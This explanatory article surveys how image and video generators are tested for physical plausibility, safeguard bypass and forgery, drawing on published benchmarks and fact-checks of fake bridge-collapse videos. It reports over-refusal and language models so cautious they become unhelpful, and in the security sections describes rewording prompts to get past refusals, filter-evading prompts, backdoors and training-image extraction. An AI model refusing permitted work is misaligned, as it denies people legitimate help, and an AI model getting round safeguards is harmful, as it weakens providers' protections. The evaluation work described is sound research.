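# Evaluating Generative AI for Physical, Security and Forgery Risks Together

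## What do the physical, security and forgery dimensions cover?

Developers, buyers and regulators test generative AI models for harmful output. Models that make images and video can do harm in at least three ways, which evaluators can treat as physical, security and forgery risks. A generated video can depict events that break physical law, a user can induce a model to produce content that its provider prohibits, and viewers can mistake a generated clip for a record of something that happened. Each of the three terms has more than one meaning, and a good result under one meaning is no evidence of a good result under another.

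A single generated video can raise physical, security and forgery questions. Suppose someone asks a video model for a clip of a road bridge collapsing into a flooded river. An engineer would want to know whether the debris falls correctly (physical), the provider whether its model should have refused the request (security), and a newsroom whether viewers will mistake the clip for real footage (forgery). After the Nepal floods of August 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a similar video of a bridge falling into floodwater, which an online tool rated as 100% likely to be AI-generated.

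### Generators and the tests for them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture, and a text-to-video model turns one into a sequence of frames. Many of these systems are diffusion models. *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures in small steps until little but noise remains, and the model learns to predict that noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the noise added. To generate output, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, guided by an encoded form of the prompt. A model trained this way on footage of collapses learns what falling concrete tends to look like, but its training objective has no term for gravity or the strength of steel.

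A benchmark is a set of test prompts with a procedure for scoring the outputs, and a metric is the rule that turns those outputs into a number. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has four main metrics. Refusal rate is the proportion of prompts that end in a safety refusal. Prompt-image consistency is how faithfully the picture follows the request, harmful or not. The other two metrics measure how fully the picture carries out the harmful function that the prompt asked for, and how usable it would be for that purpose. These two scores can differ, since a picture may show a harmful target clearly and still be too garbled to use.

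Scoring thousands of pictures by hand is slow, so many benchmarks use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's output against written criteria. In *FVH-Bench*, each judge receives the prompt, the picture and the same written rubric for a given metric. Judge models can make mistakes, so evaluators compare their scores with human judgments. In *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge used for harmful video agreed with human annotators 86% of the time.

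A detector estimates whether a file came from a generator or a camera, usually by returning a confidence score. Recall measures the share of generated files it catches, and the false positive rate measures the share of authentic files it wrongly flags. Safety papers often apply these two rates to other tasks. In *FVH-Bench*, for example, recall is the share of *harmful* images that a filter identifies, whatever their origin.

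### Physical plausibility and physical safety

Physical plausibility is how far generated content obeys physical law and everyday physical expectations. Fact-checks of videos of collapsing bridges show how it fails. *More AI Visuals Go Viral as Ones Showing Scenes From Nepal Floods*, from the Indian news site The Quint, debunks a clip with unrealistic balance and momentum, in which a man on top of a falling truck stays upright as it enters the water, while other people run towards the break. The Quint's Hindi fact-check *फ्लाईओवर गिरने का यह वायरल वीडियो असली नहीं* describes a video that is inconsistent about whether an object still exists. A flyover's span collapses completely and later reappears intact, with the rubble still lying underneath.

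Either failure can occur even when the picture quality is high. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VBench-2.0* that earlier video benchmarks mainly measured "superficial faithfulness", such as the beauty of single frames, smoothness over time and basic agreement with the prompt. A clip can do well on all of these and still violate the laws of mechanics. Following the prompt can even make a clip less plausible. If a film-maker asks for a bridge that falls upwards, a model that follows the request will produce something physically absurd, so plausibility tests make sense only for prompts that call for ordinary physics.

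Physical safety is the separate question of whether acting on generated content could injure people or damage things. A generated training film that shows workers sheltering under a cracked span might depict the mechanics flawlessly and still get somebody killed. Potter and colleagues' "physical harm" category is a little broader, since it includes rapid flashing that may trigger epileptic seizures in people who merely watch.

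The boundary with forgery is less clear. In December 2025 an image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, circulated after a minor earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half overnight while it inspected the structure, and found no damage. LBC reported that 32 services were delayed. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident. The trains were stopped only because people thought the image might be real. An "AI-generated" label would have prevented the disruption, but it would not protect the viewer with epilepsy or the workers under the span. A workable test is therefore whether the danger would remain if the content were honestly labelled. If it would, the case belongs under physical safety. If the danger depends on mistaken belief, the case belongs mainly under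 forgery risk.

### Security: prohibited output and protection of the model

Security here means how well a model and its safeguards prevent prohibited output, both under ordinary use, where the request is plain, and under adversarial use, where someone has worded or disguised the request to get past the safeguards. Benchmarks do not always cover both. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests the safety of image models only with typical user requests, so a good score does not show that a model would resist a determined attacker.

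Safeguards can reject the prompt before generation or block the finished picture afterward, so *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two rates. The bypass rate is the share of prohibited requests that the system does not refuse or block, and the harmful generation rate is the share that yield content judged harmful.

Whether the model should have refused the bridge video depends on what the user asked for. A nameless bridge collapsing in a disaster film is harmless, and refusing to generate it would be over-refusal, the refusal of an acceptable request. The same collapse becomes a fake report if the user adds a real bridge's name, a news channel's logo and today's date. Commercial safeguards react to this difference, at least when it shows in the wording of the prompt. When Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a research collection of fake news videos for *From Cheap Fakes to Pure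 Synthesis*, direct prompts for disaster-related fake news were often refused, and the researchers had to reword them.

Other writers use "security" to mean protecting the model itself. Fan and colleagues use it to mean resistance to adversarial attacks, which exploit a weakness through small changes to the input, and backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger that later makes the model misbehave. They classify training data leaks under privacy. *Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes one such leak, in which researchers got Google's image model Imagen to output photographs of real people. An attack on the model that produces prohibited output counts under both meanings, but a model can refuse every improper request for a picture of a bridge collapse and still leak its training pictures.

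The vocabulary is loose, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. The preprint abstract of *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for video generators, uses the term "security risks", while the conference version has "safety risks" in the same sentence. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's market regulator, SAMR, published a national standard on generative AI services with the English title *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translates "Basic security requirements" as "Basic Safety Requirements" in its version, *Cybersecurity Technology*.

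### Forgery: making a fake and finding it out

Forgery risk is the risk that people mistake AI output for an authentic record, or for a real person's image, voice or work. It depends on how convincing the generator's output can be and whether anyone else can detect the forgery or trace it to its source.

A forged video can spread widely even if it is poorly made. The Journal's *Debunked* describes a generated clip of a dam failing in which a person on the road briefly grows a second head. A compilation that mixed this clip with real flood footage had more than 8.2 million views on Facebook. Deccan Chronicle's *Viral Norway Bridge Collapse Video Debunked as AI-Generated Hoax* lists "physics-defying splashes" in another widely shared clip. Nobody counted how many viewers believed either clip, but bad physics evidently did not keep the clips from circulating as news.

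Forgery also depends on how a clip is presented. The Quint traced the video of the man on the truck to posts from March 2026, months before the flood that it supposedly showed. The Quint's *Video of Transformation of Howrah Bridge Under BJP Govt Is AI-Generated* covers a video of a rebuilt bus station in Howrah, India, which its maker had openly captioned as an AI-generated concept. Other people then passed it off as a finished project. Safeguards applied when these videos were generated could not have detected how they would later be used. Genuine footage can be misused too. The Journal found a real video of floodwater around a Buddha statue, online since at least 2024, that a post had presented as new. A detector would be right to class this video as authentic, but the post would still be false. Luo and colleagues make the general point that detecting synthetic pixels does not settle whether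 a news video is fake, because the deception lies in the relation between the footage and the claim attached to it.

Detectability is how reliably a detector can tell a model's output from authentic material. Tracing goes further and identifies the source. When a video of damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge appeared in November 2026, two online tools detected generative AI in it, and one also identified the software as Google's, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Detection and tracing can rest on different evidence. In the case of the Howrah video, a detector inferred from the look of the file that it was 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. A second tool then found SynthID, a Google watermark. A watermark is a signal placed in generated content so that its origin can be checked later, and finding one is much more direct evidence than an inference from the file's appearance. However,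 *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) points out that watermarks identify only the output of providers who cooperate. Provenance records, which are signed statements attached to a file about how it was made and changed, can disappear when a platform re-encodes the file.

Authors also use different terms for identifying the model that produced a file. Fan and colleagues call this "traceability". Wang and colleagues call it "attribution" and reserve "traceability" for following how content was made and spread.

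Convincing fakes also do damage that no test of a single clip can measure. In Mother Jones' *Fake war videos are degrading our trust in reality* (2026), AI content specialist Jeremy Carrasco says the deeper harm is that viewers begin to doubt real footage once fakes are common and convincing enough. A detector with a high false positive rate would add to that doubt.

### Which direction is good

Higher scores are better for physical plausibility, and fewer hazardous outputs are better for physical safety. For security, lower rates of bypass, harmful generation and over-refusal are all better. Over-refusal matters because a model that refused every request would have a perfect bypass rate but be useless. Papers also report the same measure in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues give the share of images free of prohibited content, so higher is better, while Potter and colleagues give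 the share that is harmful.

For forgery, high detectability is good but high realism is worrying, because a clip that looks like a phone recording of a real collapse is more likely to pass for one. Film studios pay for that same realism, and video quality benchmarks reward it. Realism and plausibility are separate properties, as the man on the truck shows, but correcting his fall would remove one of the clues by which The Quint recognised the clip as a fake.

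### How the three relate to wider lists

The physical, security and forgery dimensions are a working grouping that no known standard uses, and published standards divide the field in other ways. The Chinese standard on generative AI services has chapters on training data, the model and safety measures. Its companion on large models, SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), sorts its metrics into understanding and generation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a recommendation on foundation models. Its criteria include functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Another ITU recommendation, F.748.57 (2025), sets technical requirements for different generation tasks in generative multimedia applications.

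Researchers more often work from lists of "trustworthiness" dimensions. The list that Huang and colleagues apply to image models consists of truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. Newcomers can easily misread "truthfulness", which concerns facts for a text model but for an image model means that the picture contains what the prompt asked for.

| Wider heading | Meaning for an image or video generator | Relation to the three dimensions |
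|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The output shows what the prompt asked for | Mostly outside; overlaps with physical plausibility when the prompt describes an ordinary physical event |
| Safety | The output contains nothing prohibited or hazardous | Security and physical safety |
| Robustness | Results stay stable when the wording of the prompt changes | Security, if the new wording lets prohibited content through; otherwise outside |
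| Fairness | The output does not repeat stereotypes about groups | Outside |
| Privacy | The output does not expose personal data | Outside as data leakage; touches forgery when the output is a real person's likeness |
| No heading of its own | People can tell the output from an authentic record and trace it | Forgery risk |

Neither Xu and colleagues, with six headings, nor Potter and colleagues, with five, give forgery, the last row, a separate heading. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers it under authenticity and controllability, and the one by Fan and colleagues covers it under responsibility.

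The physical, security and forgery dimensions do not cover fairness, copyright, leakage of training data, adherence to the prompt, or what *TrustLLM*, a study of language models, calls machine ethics. Each of these needs its own tests. A model could score well on all three dimensions and still draw every engineer at a fallen bridge as a man, reproduce a photographer's copyrighted picture of the bridge, or put four lorries on the deck when the prompt asked for two.

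## Why assess the three together?

Specialists can test a generator's physics, its safeguards and the detectability of its output separately, so a joint assessment has to offer something that three reports cannot. There are four arguments for it, though the evidence for them is uneven. A single output can fail on several dimensions at once. General capability may drive all three risks. A fix on one dimension can change another without anyone noticing. Finally, a provider makes one decision about whether to release a model.

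### When failures coincide

Suppose a user gets a video model to produce a fake news report of a bridge collapse. If the debris falls convincingly and no detector flags the file, the forgery is ready to use. A refusal would have prevented the clip, a detector could have exposed it, and unrealistic physics would at least have given fact-checkers a clue.

Separate benchmarks cannot show how often these failures coincide. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are prohibited content that got past the safeguards, and a detector misses 10% of the same model's outputs. The share that is both prohibited and undetected could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It would be 1% if the two failures were statistically independent, but there is little reason to assume that, since a model that renders a harmful scene clearly may also render it realistically.

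To find the true share, evaluators have to score the same outputs on every dimension. Testing the same models on every dimension is easier, but it only shows which models have several weaknesses, not whether those weaknesses occur together in a single image.

### Does general capability drive all three?

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a common cause. It compares diffusion models with unified multimodal generators, which handle both language and images in one model and tend to understand complicated prompts better. The diffusion models tested were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Large Turbo, and the unified generators were Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

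To test for unsafe content, the researchers collected 1,184 prompts, mostly from the image board 4chan, the prompt-sharing site Lexica and an existing research dataset. They switched off all external safety mechanisms and had each model make ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in total. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled each picture safe or unsafe. On a sample of 400 pictures, it agreed with human annotators 89.2% of the time.

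The unified generators produced more unsafe pictures on every prompt set, though the gap was sometimes very small. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the average unsafe share was 28% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% for the Turbo version. The unified generators ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61% for Janus Pro.

The ranking of individual models also depended on the classifier. Leng and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second classifier and describe the results as consistent, but on the same long prompts, Janus now had the lowest unsafe share of all seven models, at 31%, below both versions of Stable Diffusion. The second classifier agreed with humans only 73.5% of the time, so the first set of results deserves more weight. Still, the ranking is less reliable than the headline finding suggests.

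To assess forgery risk, the researchers had each model make one picture for each of 2,000 harmless captions from two photograph collections. They ran the 14,000 pictures through two commercial detectors and two open-source ones. All four tended to miss more pictures from the unified generators. The gap was widest for AIorNot-SigLIP2, an open-source detector. On one caption set, it caught more than 81% of the Stable Diffusion pictures but only 60% of VILA-U's and 48% of Janus's.

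Leng and colleagues noticed that complicated prompts often made the diffusion models produce garbled pixels or a picture of the prompt's own words. To check whether this was why the models looked safer, they took 50 of the 4chan prompts, wrote a harmless version of each, and counted the damaged pictures.

With the unsafe prompts, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, and 66% of those from the Turbo version. The shares were similar with the harmless prompts, at 75.5% and 66.5%, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. No unified generator went above 5.5% on either set, and Janus Pro and VILA-U produced no damaged pictures. The classifier marked 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models had an unsafe share of zero because they could not follow the instructions.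 The capability confound is the mistake of reading such a score as evidence of a safeguard.

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that unified generators turn a vague prompt into a more toxic one before drawing it. When they asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the long prompts, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.37 to between 0.12 and 0.25, which counts against this explanation.

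The main cause of the detection gap, by contrast, was that existing detectors had learned mostly from diffusion pictures. When Leng and colleagues trained one of the open-source detectors, DE-FAKE, from scratch on output from all seven models, it identified over 90% of each model's pictures. Training it on Janus alone made it nearly perfect on Janus and poor on the others. Much of the original gap therefore came from the detectors' training data rather than from how realistic the pictures were.

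Language understanding still mattered. When captions were longer and more detailed, the retrained detector's success rate fell from 93% to 80% on TokenFlow and from 98% to 88% on VILA-U, but stayed near 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Leng and colleagues conclude that unified generators use the extra detail to make more realistic scenes.

So a better grasp of language can plausibly raise both security risk and forgery risk. The study does not show that greater capability in general does so, because the two model families differ in more than how well they understand prompts. It also used harmful prompts for one test and harmless captions for the other, so it does not show whether the unsafe pictures were hard to detect. It is reasonable to guess that a more capable model will also get the physics right, but the study did not test physical plausibility, so its results neither support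 nor contradict that guess.

### Side effects and the release decision

A developer who repairs one weakness and reruns only the matching test will miss any effect on the others. Leng and colleagues cite an example from *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of successive Stable Diffusion versions. Newer versions produced fewer unsafe pictures, but their social biases grew stronger, and detectors trained on older versions did worse on the newer ones. A developer who ran only a security test would have seen only the improvement. The example does not prove that the safety work caused the other changes, since a new version differs from its predecessor in many ways, but the developer would need to know about them either way.

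Joint testing can also save work. Fan and colleagues point out that attacks built for security testing can double as stress tests for fairness and for responsibility, their heading for identifying and tracing AI content. For instance, if a prompt gets a model to produce a fake news report despite its safeguards, the report can also be used as a realistic test file for a detector. Only measuring the trade-offs can show how much a given fix worsens results on another dimension.

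The argument from the release decision does not depend on an experiment, but it is easy to overstate because providers can do more than release a model or withhold it. They can add a filter, block prompts that name real people, or limit access to certain customers. They still need evidence about the exact version and settings they plan to offer. If the security result comes from a test with the filters on and the detection result comes from last year's version, the two together do not describe any product that a customer will use.

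Results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 show the problem with combining figures from separate studies. Huang and colleagues found unsafe content in 53% of pictures from the Large version and 47% from Large Turbo. Leng and colleagues, using long prompts, found 28% and 20%. Turbo was safer in both studies, but the studies used different prompts and judges, and their figures are far apart. Someone who took Large's figure from Leng and Turbo's from Huang would wrongly conclude that Large was safer.

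### What broad suites reveal

A broad suite avoids this by running many tests on one set of models. *TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on more than 25 fine-grained dimensions, which add machine ethics, among other things, to the five headings used for image models. The longer 2025 version of the paper gives scores for eight image generators, 19 language models and ten models that answer questions about images.

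TrustGen generates fresh test cases because a fixed set soon becomes outdated, and models may have seen it in training. A "metadata curator" gathers raw material from existing datasets, the web or another AI model, and a "test case builder" turns it into prompts. A "contextual variator" then rewords the prompts or changes their length and format, so that results do not depend on one phrasing. People check that the rewording has not changed the meaning.

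Not every test uses all three parts. The image tests of safety, fairness, robustness and privacy skip the contextual variator. For image safety, a language model first writes a harmless picture description, and GPT-3.5 then rewrites it to include words drawn at random from a pool of unsafe terms. Huang and colleagues used this two-step method because most language models refused to write unsafe descriptions from scratch.

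Huang and colleagues draw four main conclusions across all model types. Leading models do well overall but remain weak in areas such as fairness, privacy and resistance to hallucination. Open models now rival proprietary ones, and the gap between the best models has narrowed. Finally, the dimensions affect one another and the model's usefulness, which the researchers call a "ripple effect". Their clearest example is language models so cautious that they become unhelpful even on harmless questions, which is weak evidence about image generators.

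The image results show that a buyer who looked only at a model's safety score could miss a privacy problem. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 had the highest safety score of the eight models, 94 out of 100, which Huang and colleagues credit to its external moderation system, but it also had the lowest privacy score, 63.

*MMDT*, the suite by Xu and colleagues, covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, resistance to adversarial prompts, and performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. Its safety test for image generators uses 1,080 prompts of three kinds: plain harmful requests, requests reworded to look innocent, and prompts optimized to evade filters. The hallucination test measures how often an image shows what a difficult prompt describes. The table shows the average safety results beside the hallucination results.

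| Image generator | Harmful generation rate | Bypass rate | Accuracy on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 11.7% | 38.8% | 34.3% |
| DALL·E 3 | 13.8% | 72.8% | 38.7% |
| DALL·E 2 | 14.7% | 78.4% | 27.4% |
| DF-IF | 20.6% | 99.7% | 25.4% |
| Openjourney | 21.5% | 96.8% | 26.7% |
| Dreamlike | 23.4% | 100% | 26.1% |
| SDXL | 25.8% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Flux | 30.6% | 100% | 39.7% |

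Flux followed difficult prompts best and produced the most harmful content, which fits the idea that capability raises risk. But DALL·E 3 was almost as accurate and had less than half of Flux's harmful generation rate, probably because it blocked some requests and Flux blocked none. If so, a capable model need not be harmful if it has safeguards. Eight models are too few to settle this. Also, among the generators that blocked almost nothing, SDXL was the least accurate yet had the second-highest harmful generation rate.

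More requests can also get through without the model generating more harmful pictures. Rewording requests to look innocent raised DALL·E 3's bypass rate from 50% to 95%, while its harmful generation rate fell slightly, from 12% to 11%.

No model did best on every perspective. Nova Canvas, Amazon's image generator, had the best average on safety and on adversarial prompts. But its pictures came closest to the originals in the test for memorized training images, and it scored worst for sacrificing historical accuracy to diversity.

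### The case against

Broad test suites may examine each risk less closely. Xu and colleagues spread 1,080 safety prompts over three kinds of request and at least 30 risk categories, which leaves about a dozen prompts or fewer for each combination. One more harmful picture can then raise a combination's rate by eight points or more. TrustGen's image safety test leaves out prompts designed to evade safeguards. Leng and colleagues tested only two risks, which left them room to discover that damaged pictures were lowering the unsafe scores. A suite that only recorded the scores would have made Stable Diffusion look safer than it was.

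This is a good objection to testing all three risks with one shallow suite, but a weaker one to running several in-depth tests on an agreed set of models, although that costs more.

The three dimensions also call for different experts. Judging whether a bridge would fall the way it is shown falling takes an engineer, while getting past a filter and examining a file for traces of generation each require different training. Leng and colleagues used existing classifiers and detectors to cover two of the dimensions, but the three safety classifiers they considered agreed with human annotators 59%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. A team without the expertise to run that comparison might have picked the worst one. Separate expert teams could do the work instead, without sharing methods, as long as they fix the model versions and settings in advance and share the outputs.

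The most serious worry about reporting three scores side by side is that people may be tempted to combine them into a total. TrustGen already reports an average, which ranks the open model CogView-3-Plus first among image generators, with 74.96 to DALL·E 3's 72.52. CogView-3-Plus scored only 71 on safety, against 94 for DALL·E 3, but a strong privacy score made up the difference.

The order itself is uncertain because the 2025 version reports two different fairness scores for DALL·E 3, 66.10 in the overall table and 92.38 in the chapter on fairness. With the second score, DALL·E 3 would average 77.8. CogView-3-Plus could not match that even with 95.5, the highest fairness score the chapter reports for any image model. A reader who saw only the averages could not detect this discrepancy.

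None of this is a reason to avoid testing the same models for all three risks. Combining the results into one score is a separate step that needs its own justification, and the arguments for joint assessment do not depend on it. Evaluators can see coinciding failures, common causes and side effects only if the results are kept separate, and a provider deciding whether to release a model can read three results as easily as one.

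### How few studies cover all three

Studies that measure physical plausibility, security and forgery risk on the same models appear to be rare. Leng and colleagues measured security and forgery risk but not physics. Neither TrustGen nor *MMDT* tests image generators for physical plausibility or detectability. *MMDT*'s closest task to a physics test is generating three objects in stated positions, which every image generator did correctly less than 3% of the time. That task tests whether a model follows instructions, since an apple can physically sit on either side of a cup. Another suite for image generators, *T2ISafety*, has 12 tasks and 44 categories, but judging by its title, it covers only fairness, toxicity and privacy.

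All four projects tested still images, which can show an impossible shadow or an unsupported bridge deck but not debris falling at the wrong speed or a collapsed span reappearing intact. The projects provide no joint results for video generators, where all three risks are easiest to see in a single output.

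## How are physical plausibility and physical safety measured?

Evaluators measure physical plausibility in three main ways. They can have a judge model rate a whole clip, ask it yes/no questions about a particular scene, or track the objects in the clip and calculate whether their motion and geometry are possible. They need separate tests to measure physical safety.

### Overall ratings

To get an overall rating, the evaluator gives a judge model the prompt and some frames from the clip, asks how physically realistic the clip is, and averages the answers over many prompts. The method requires few resources and works for any subject. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broad benchmark for text-to-video models, relies on such judgments from both people and judge models. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six earlier benchmarks against its own list of 25 physical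 dimensions and found that PhyWorldBench covered the most, with ten.

The trouble with overall ratings is that judge models hand out top marks too freely. Chen and colleagues had a judge model score clips directly on a set of physical dimensions, then scored the same dimensions from measurements. The judge gave the maximum 73.7% of the time, against 15.5% for the measurements. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, while the measured scores reached 0.84. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

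PhyWorldBench also contains prompts that deliberately ask for impossible physics. With an ordinary prompt, such as an apple falling from a branch, a good result doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction or respected physics, because both lead to the same clip. They lead to different clips if the prompt asks for an apple that floats up from the branch into the sky. A model that still generates a falling apple has ignored the request and reproduced what it usually saw in training, while one that generates a rising apple has followed the prompt and may have done only that with the ordinary prompt too. As with the bridge that falls upwards, evaluators have to score such prompts separately from ordinary ones.

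### Yes/no questions about a scene

VBench-2.0, a suite by Zheng and colleagues, covers 18 dimensions of video quality, and its physics tests are more specific than an overall rating. To test mechanics, a language model reads the prompt, without seeing any clip, and describes what the video should show. The same description is used for every video model. A filter then drops clips whose opening does not match the prompt, so that a missing object, such as an apple, is not counted as a failure of gravity. Finally, a judge model answers several yes/no questions about each remaining clip. Zheng and colleagues deliberately make some questions redundant so that a single error by the judge has less effect.

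The tests for heat and materials work the same way. Some heat prompts state a temperature, such as dry ice at −90°C. Dry ice normally turns to gas at about −78°C, so the stated temperature changes what the clip should show. A fourth physics test uses a program instead of a judge. The program matches points on objects from frame to frame and checks whether their geometry stays consistent as the camera moves, adjusting for the camera's speed.

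Zheng and colleagues compared four leading video models and concluded that the models still struggled with simple changes to an object during a clip. The researchers also collected human preferences to check the automatic scores.

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,115 scenes from mechanics, fluids, materials, heat, electromagnetism and chemistry. Each scene has its own eight yes/no questions, 8,920 in all. The right answer is yes for about half of the questions, which describe something a correct clip should show, and no for the rest, which describe physical errors.

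The judge also receives a note on the scene, which a language model wrote from the caption before any video was generated. The note describes the physical law involved, the expected sequence of events and the mistakes video models typically make. For each question, the judge sees only a few frames from around the relevant moment.

One of the paper's examples is an apple released from a branch. The relevant law is constant downward acceleration, *g* ≈ 9.8 m/s², so the apple's speed grows steadily and it falls ½*gt*² metres in *t* seconds. According to the note, the apple should be near the branch and slow in the early frames, about midway and visibly faster in the middle, and on the ground by the end. In the clip from the video model CogVideoX-5B, the apple hovered below the branch. The judge's answer to whether its downward speed visibly increased was no, so the model lost the point.

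That question is the only one of the scene's eight that the paper prints. The other seven in the table are invented, with answers that fit a hovering apple, to show how a scene score is calculated.

| Question | Right answer | Judge's answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the apple's downward speed visibly increase? (from the paper) | Yes | No | 0 |
| Is an apple visible below the branch at the start? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
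| Is the apple nearer the ground in the middle frames? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Does the apple reach the ground? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Does the apple hang in mid-air? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Does the apple rise after its release? | No | No | 1 |
| Does the apple break apart before touching anything? | No | No | 1 |
| Does a second apple appear from nowhere? | No | No | 1 |

The scene score is the share of answers that match, here 4/8, or 50%. The clip gets this score even though it contains no fall, and three of its four matches are for impossible events that it happened not to show. Random answers would also average 50%, so a score of 77% is only a little over halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

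Timing is another weakness. The notes describe each scene at about 1, 2 and 3.3 seconds. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second, so its entire fall from an ordinary branch could happen between two of those points. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that sampled frames can miss brief events.

They tested four open video models, with one clip per scene. Averaged over two judge models, Wan2.2-14B scored 72.8%, Cosmos-7B 72.6%, Wan2.1-1.3B 70.6% and CogVideoX-5B 68.2%. Switching judges changed each model's score by six to eight points, more than the 4.6 points between first and last. Scores varied much more with the type of question. The models averaged 90% on questions about the number of objects but 66% on appearance, which includes colour, texture and transparency.

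PhyMetric's scores agreed only weakly with people's. Fifty annotators with scientific or technical backgrounds answered the same questions as the judge model for 100 of the scenes. The rank correlation between their scene scores and the judge's was 0.20, 0.10 or 0.25, depending on which of three models served as judge. Such low correlations on identical questions make PhyMetric's score for any single clip hard to trust.

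Meng and colleagues argue that scene-specific questions are essential. When they replaced each one with a general question about whether the clip showed the described physics correctly, the judges' accuracy fell to between 47% and 49%. But if they marked the answers against the original key, as their formula implies, the scoring method explains most of that fall. A judge that gives the same answer to the same general question eight times will match a key of four yeses and four noes exactly half the time, however good its judgment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether overall ratings work. A better argument for scene questions is that a wrong answer identifies what failed, whereas a low overall rating for the apple clip would not show that the apple never accelerated.

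### Measuring the objects themselves

PVBench uses calculation instead of a judge model's opinion where possible. Each of its 600 prompts has a text-to-video version, which gives the video model only words, and an image-to-video version, which also gives it the first frame. Of the 46 dimensions scored, 21 concern instructions, common sense and picture quality, and 25 concern physics. Chen and colleagues score 17 of the physical dimensions using only measurements, four using only a judge model, including material properties and changes of phase, and the other four using both.

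For a collision between two balls, one program outlines each ball and another tracks it through the clip. The prompt states the ratio of their masses, so a third program can calculate the total momentum before and after the impact. The error is *e* = ‖**p** − **p̂**‖ / ‖**p**‖, the size of the discrepancy divided by the size of the momentum. An error below 0.30 scores five points and an error of 2 or more scores one, with intermediate scores in between. Chen and colleagues then convert the averages to a scale from 0 to 100.

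Suppose the heavier ball has twice the mass of the lighter one and rolls into it at 1 m/s. Afterwards the heavier ball moves on at 0.5 m/s and the lighter one at 0.6 m/s. If the lighter ball's mass is 1, the total momentum has dropped from 2 to 1.6, a relative error of 0.2, but the clip still gets full marks. The thresholds, which Chen and colleagues set by hand, leave room for tracking errors but also let quite large violations through.

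Even so, the scores were low. Chen and colleagues tested six models, and their average text-to-video scores across the four groups of physical dimensions ranged from 35 out of 100 for Wan2.2 to 46 for Seedance 2.5. Wan2.2 had the second-best picture quality, so poor pictures don't explain its low physics score. It also came first in PhyMetric, though against mostly different models. Mechanics and conservation laws were the hardest group for most of the models, with text-to-video scores from 18.7 for SANA-Video 2.0 to 30.0 for Seedance 2.5, which scored 92.2 for following the prompt.

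In the image-to-video version of the physics test, a safeguard that moderates content with faces blocked the videos for 69 of Seedance's 951 planned evaluations.

To check PVBench's scores, ten annotators rated clips from three models, with 15 clips for each physical dimension. The rank correlation between scores and ratings was 0.77 over all 25 dimensions, much higher than PhyMetric's. For single dimensions, it ranged from 0.87 for material properties to 0.13 for object permanence, which is whether objects continue to exist when they should. The low correlation for object permanence suggests that PVBench might miss errors such as a collapsed flyover that later reappears intact.

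Measurement was not always the better method. The four dimensions scored only by a judge model had correlations between 0.78 and 0.87, while motion continuity, which was scored only by measurement, had 0.24. Judge models may be bad at assessing motion and geometry but reasonably good at materials, heat and magnetism. That would fit the judge's correlation of 0.14 on measurable dimensions, although 15 clips per dimension are too few to be sure. Some measurements also fail to separate the models. On angular velocity, the speed at which an object rotates, every model scored between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5, which could mean that all the models are very bad at generating rotation or that the tracking is very bad at measuring it.

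### Dangerous actions with correct physics

Roboticists use video models to generate training material for robots and to try out a robot's behaviour before running it on a real machine, so a mistake in a video can lead to a mistake by a real robot. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models for this use. Each test pairs a photograph of a real robot arm in a real room with an instruction for the arm.

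Of the 1,207 tests, 533 use ordinary instructions and 345 use instructions that are feasible but awkward, for instance because another object blocks the way. Another 228 use infeasible instructions that contradict the picture or physics, such as an order to move a cup that is not there. The remaining 101 use unsafe instructions, which are orders for the robot to damage its surroundings or attack a person.

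Three people rated each of 1,260 clips on up to 13 criteria, including whether the arm stays the same arm, whether its contact with objects is plausible and whether it completes the task. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For infeasible and unsafe instructions, a higher completion score is worse.

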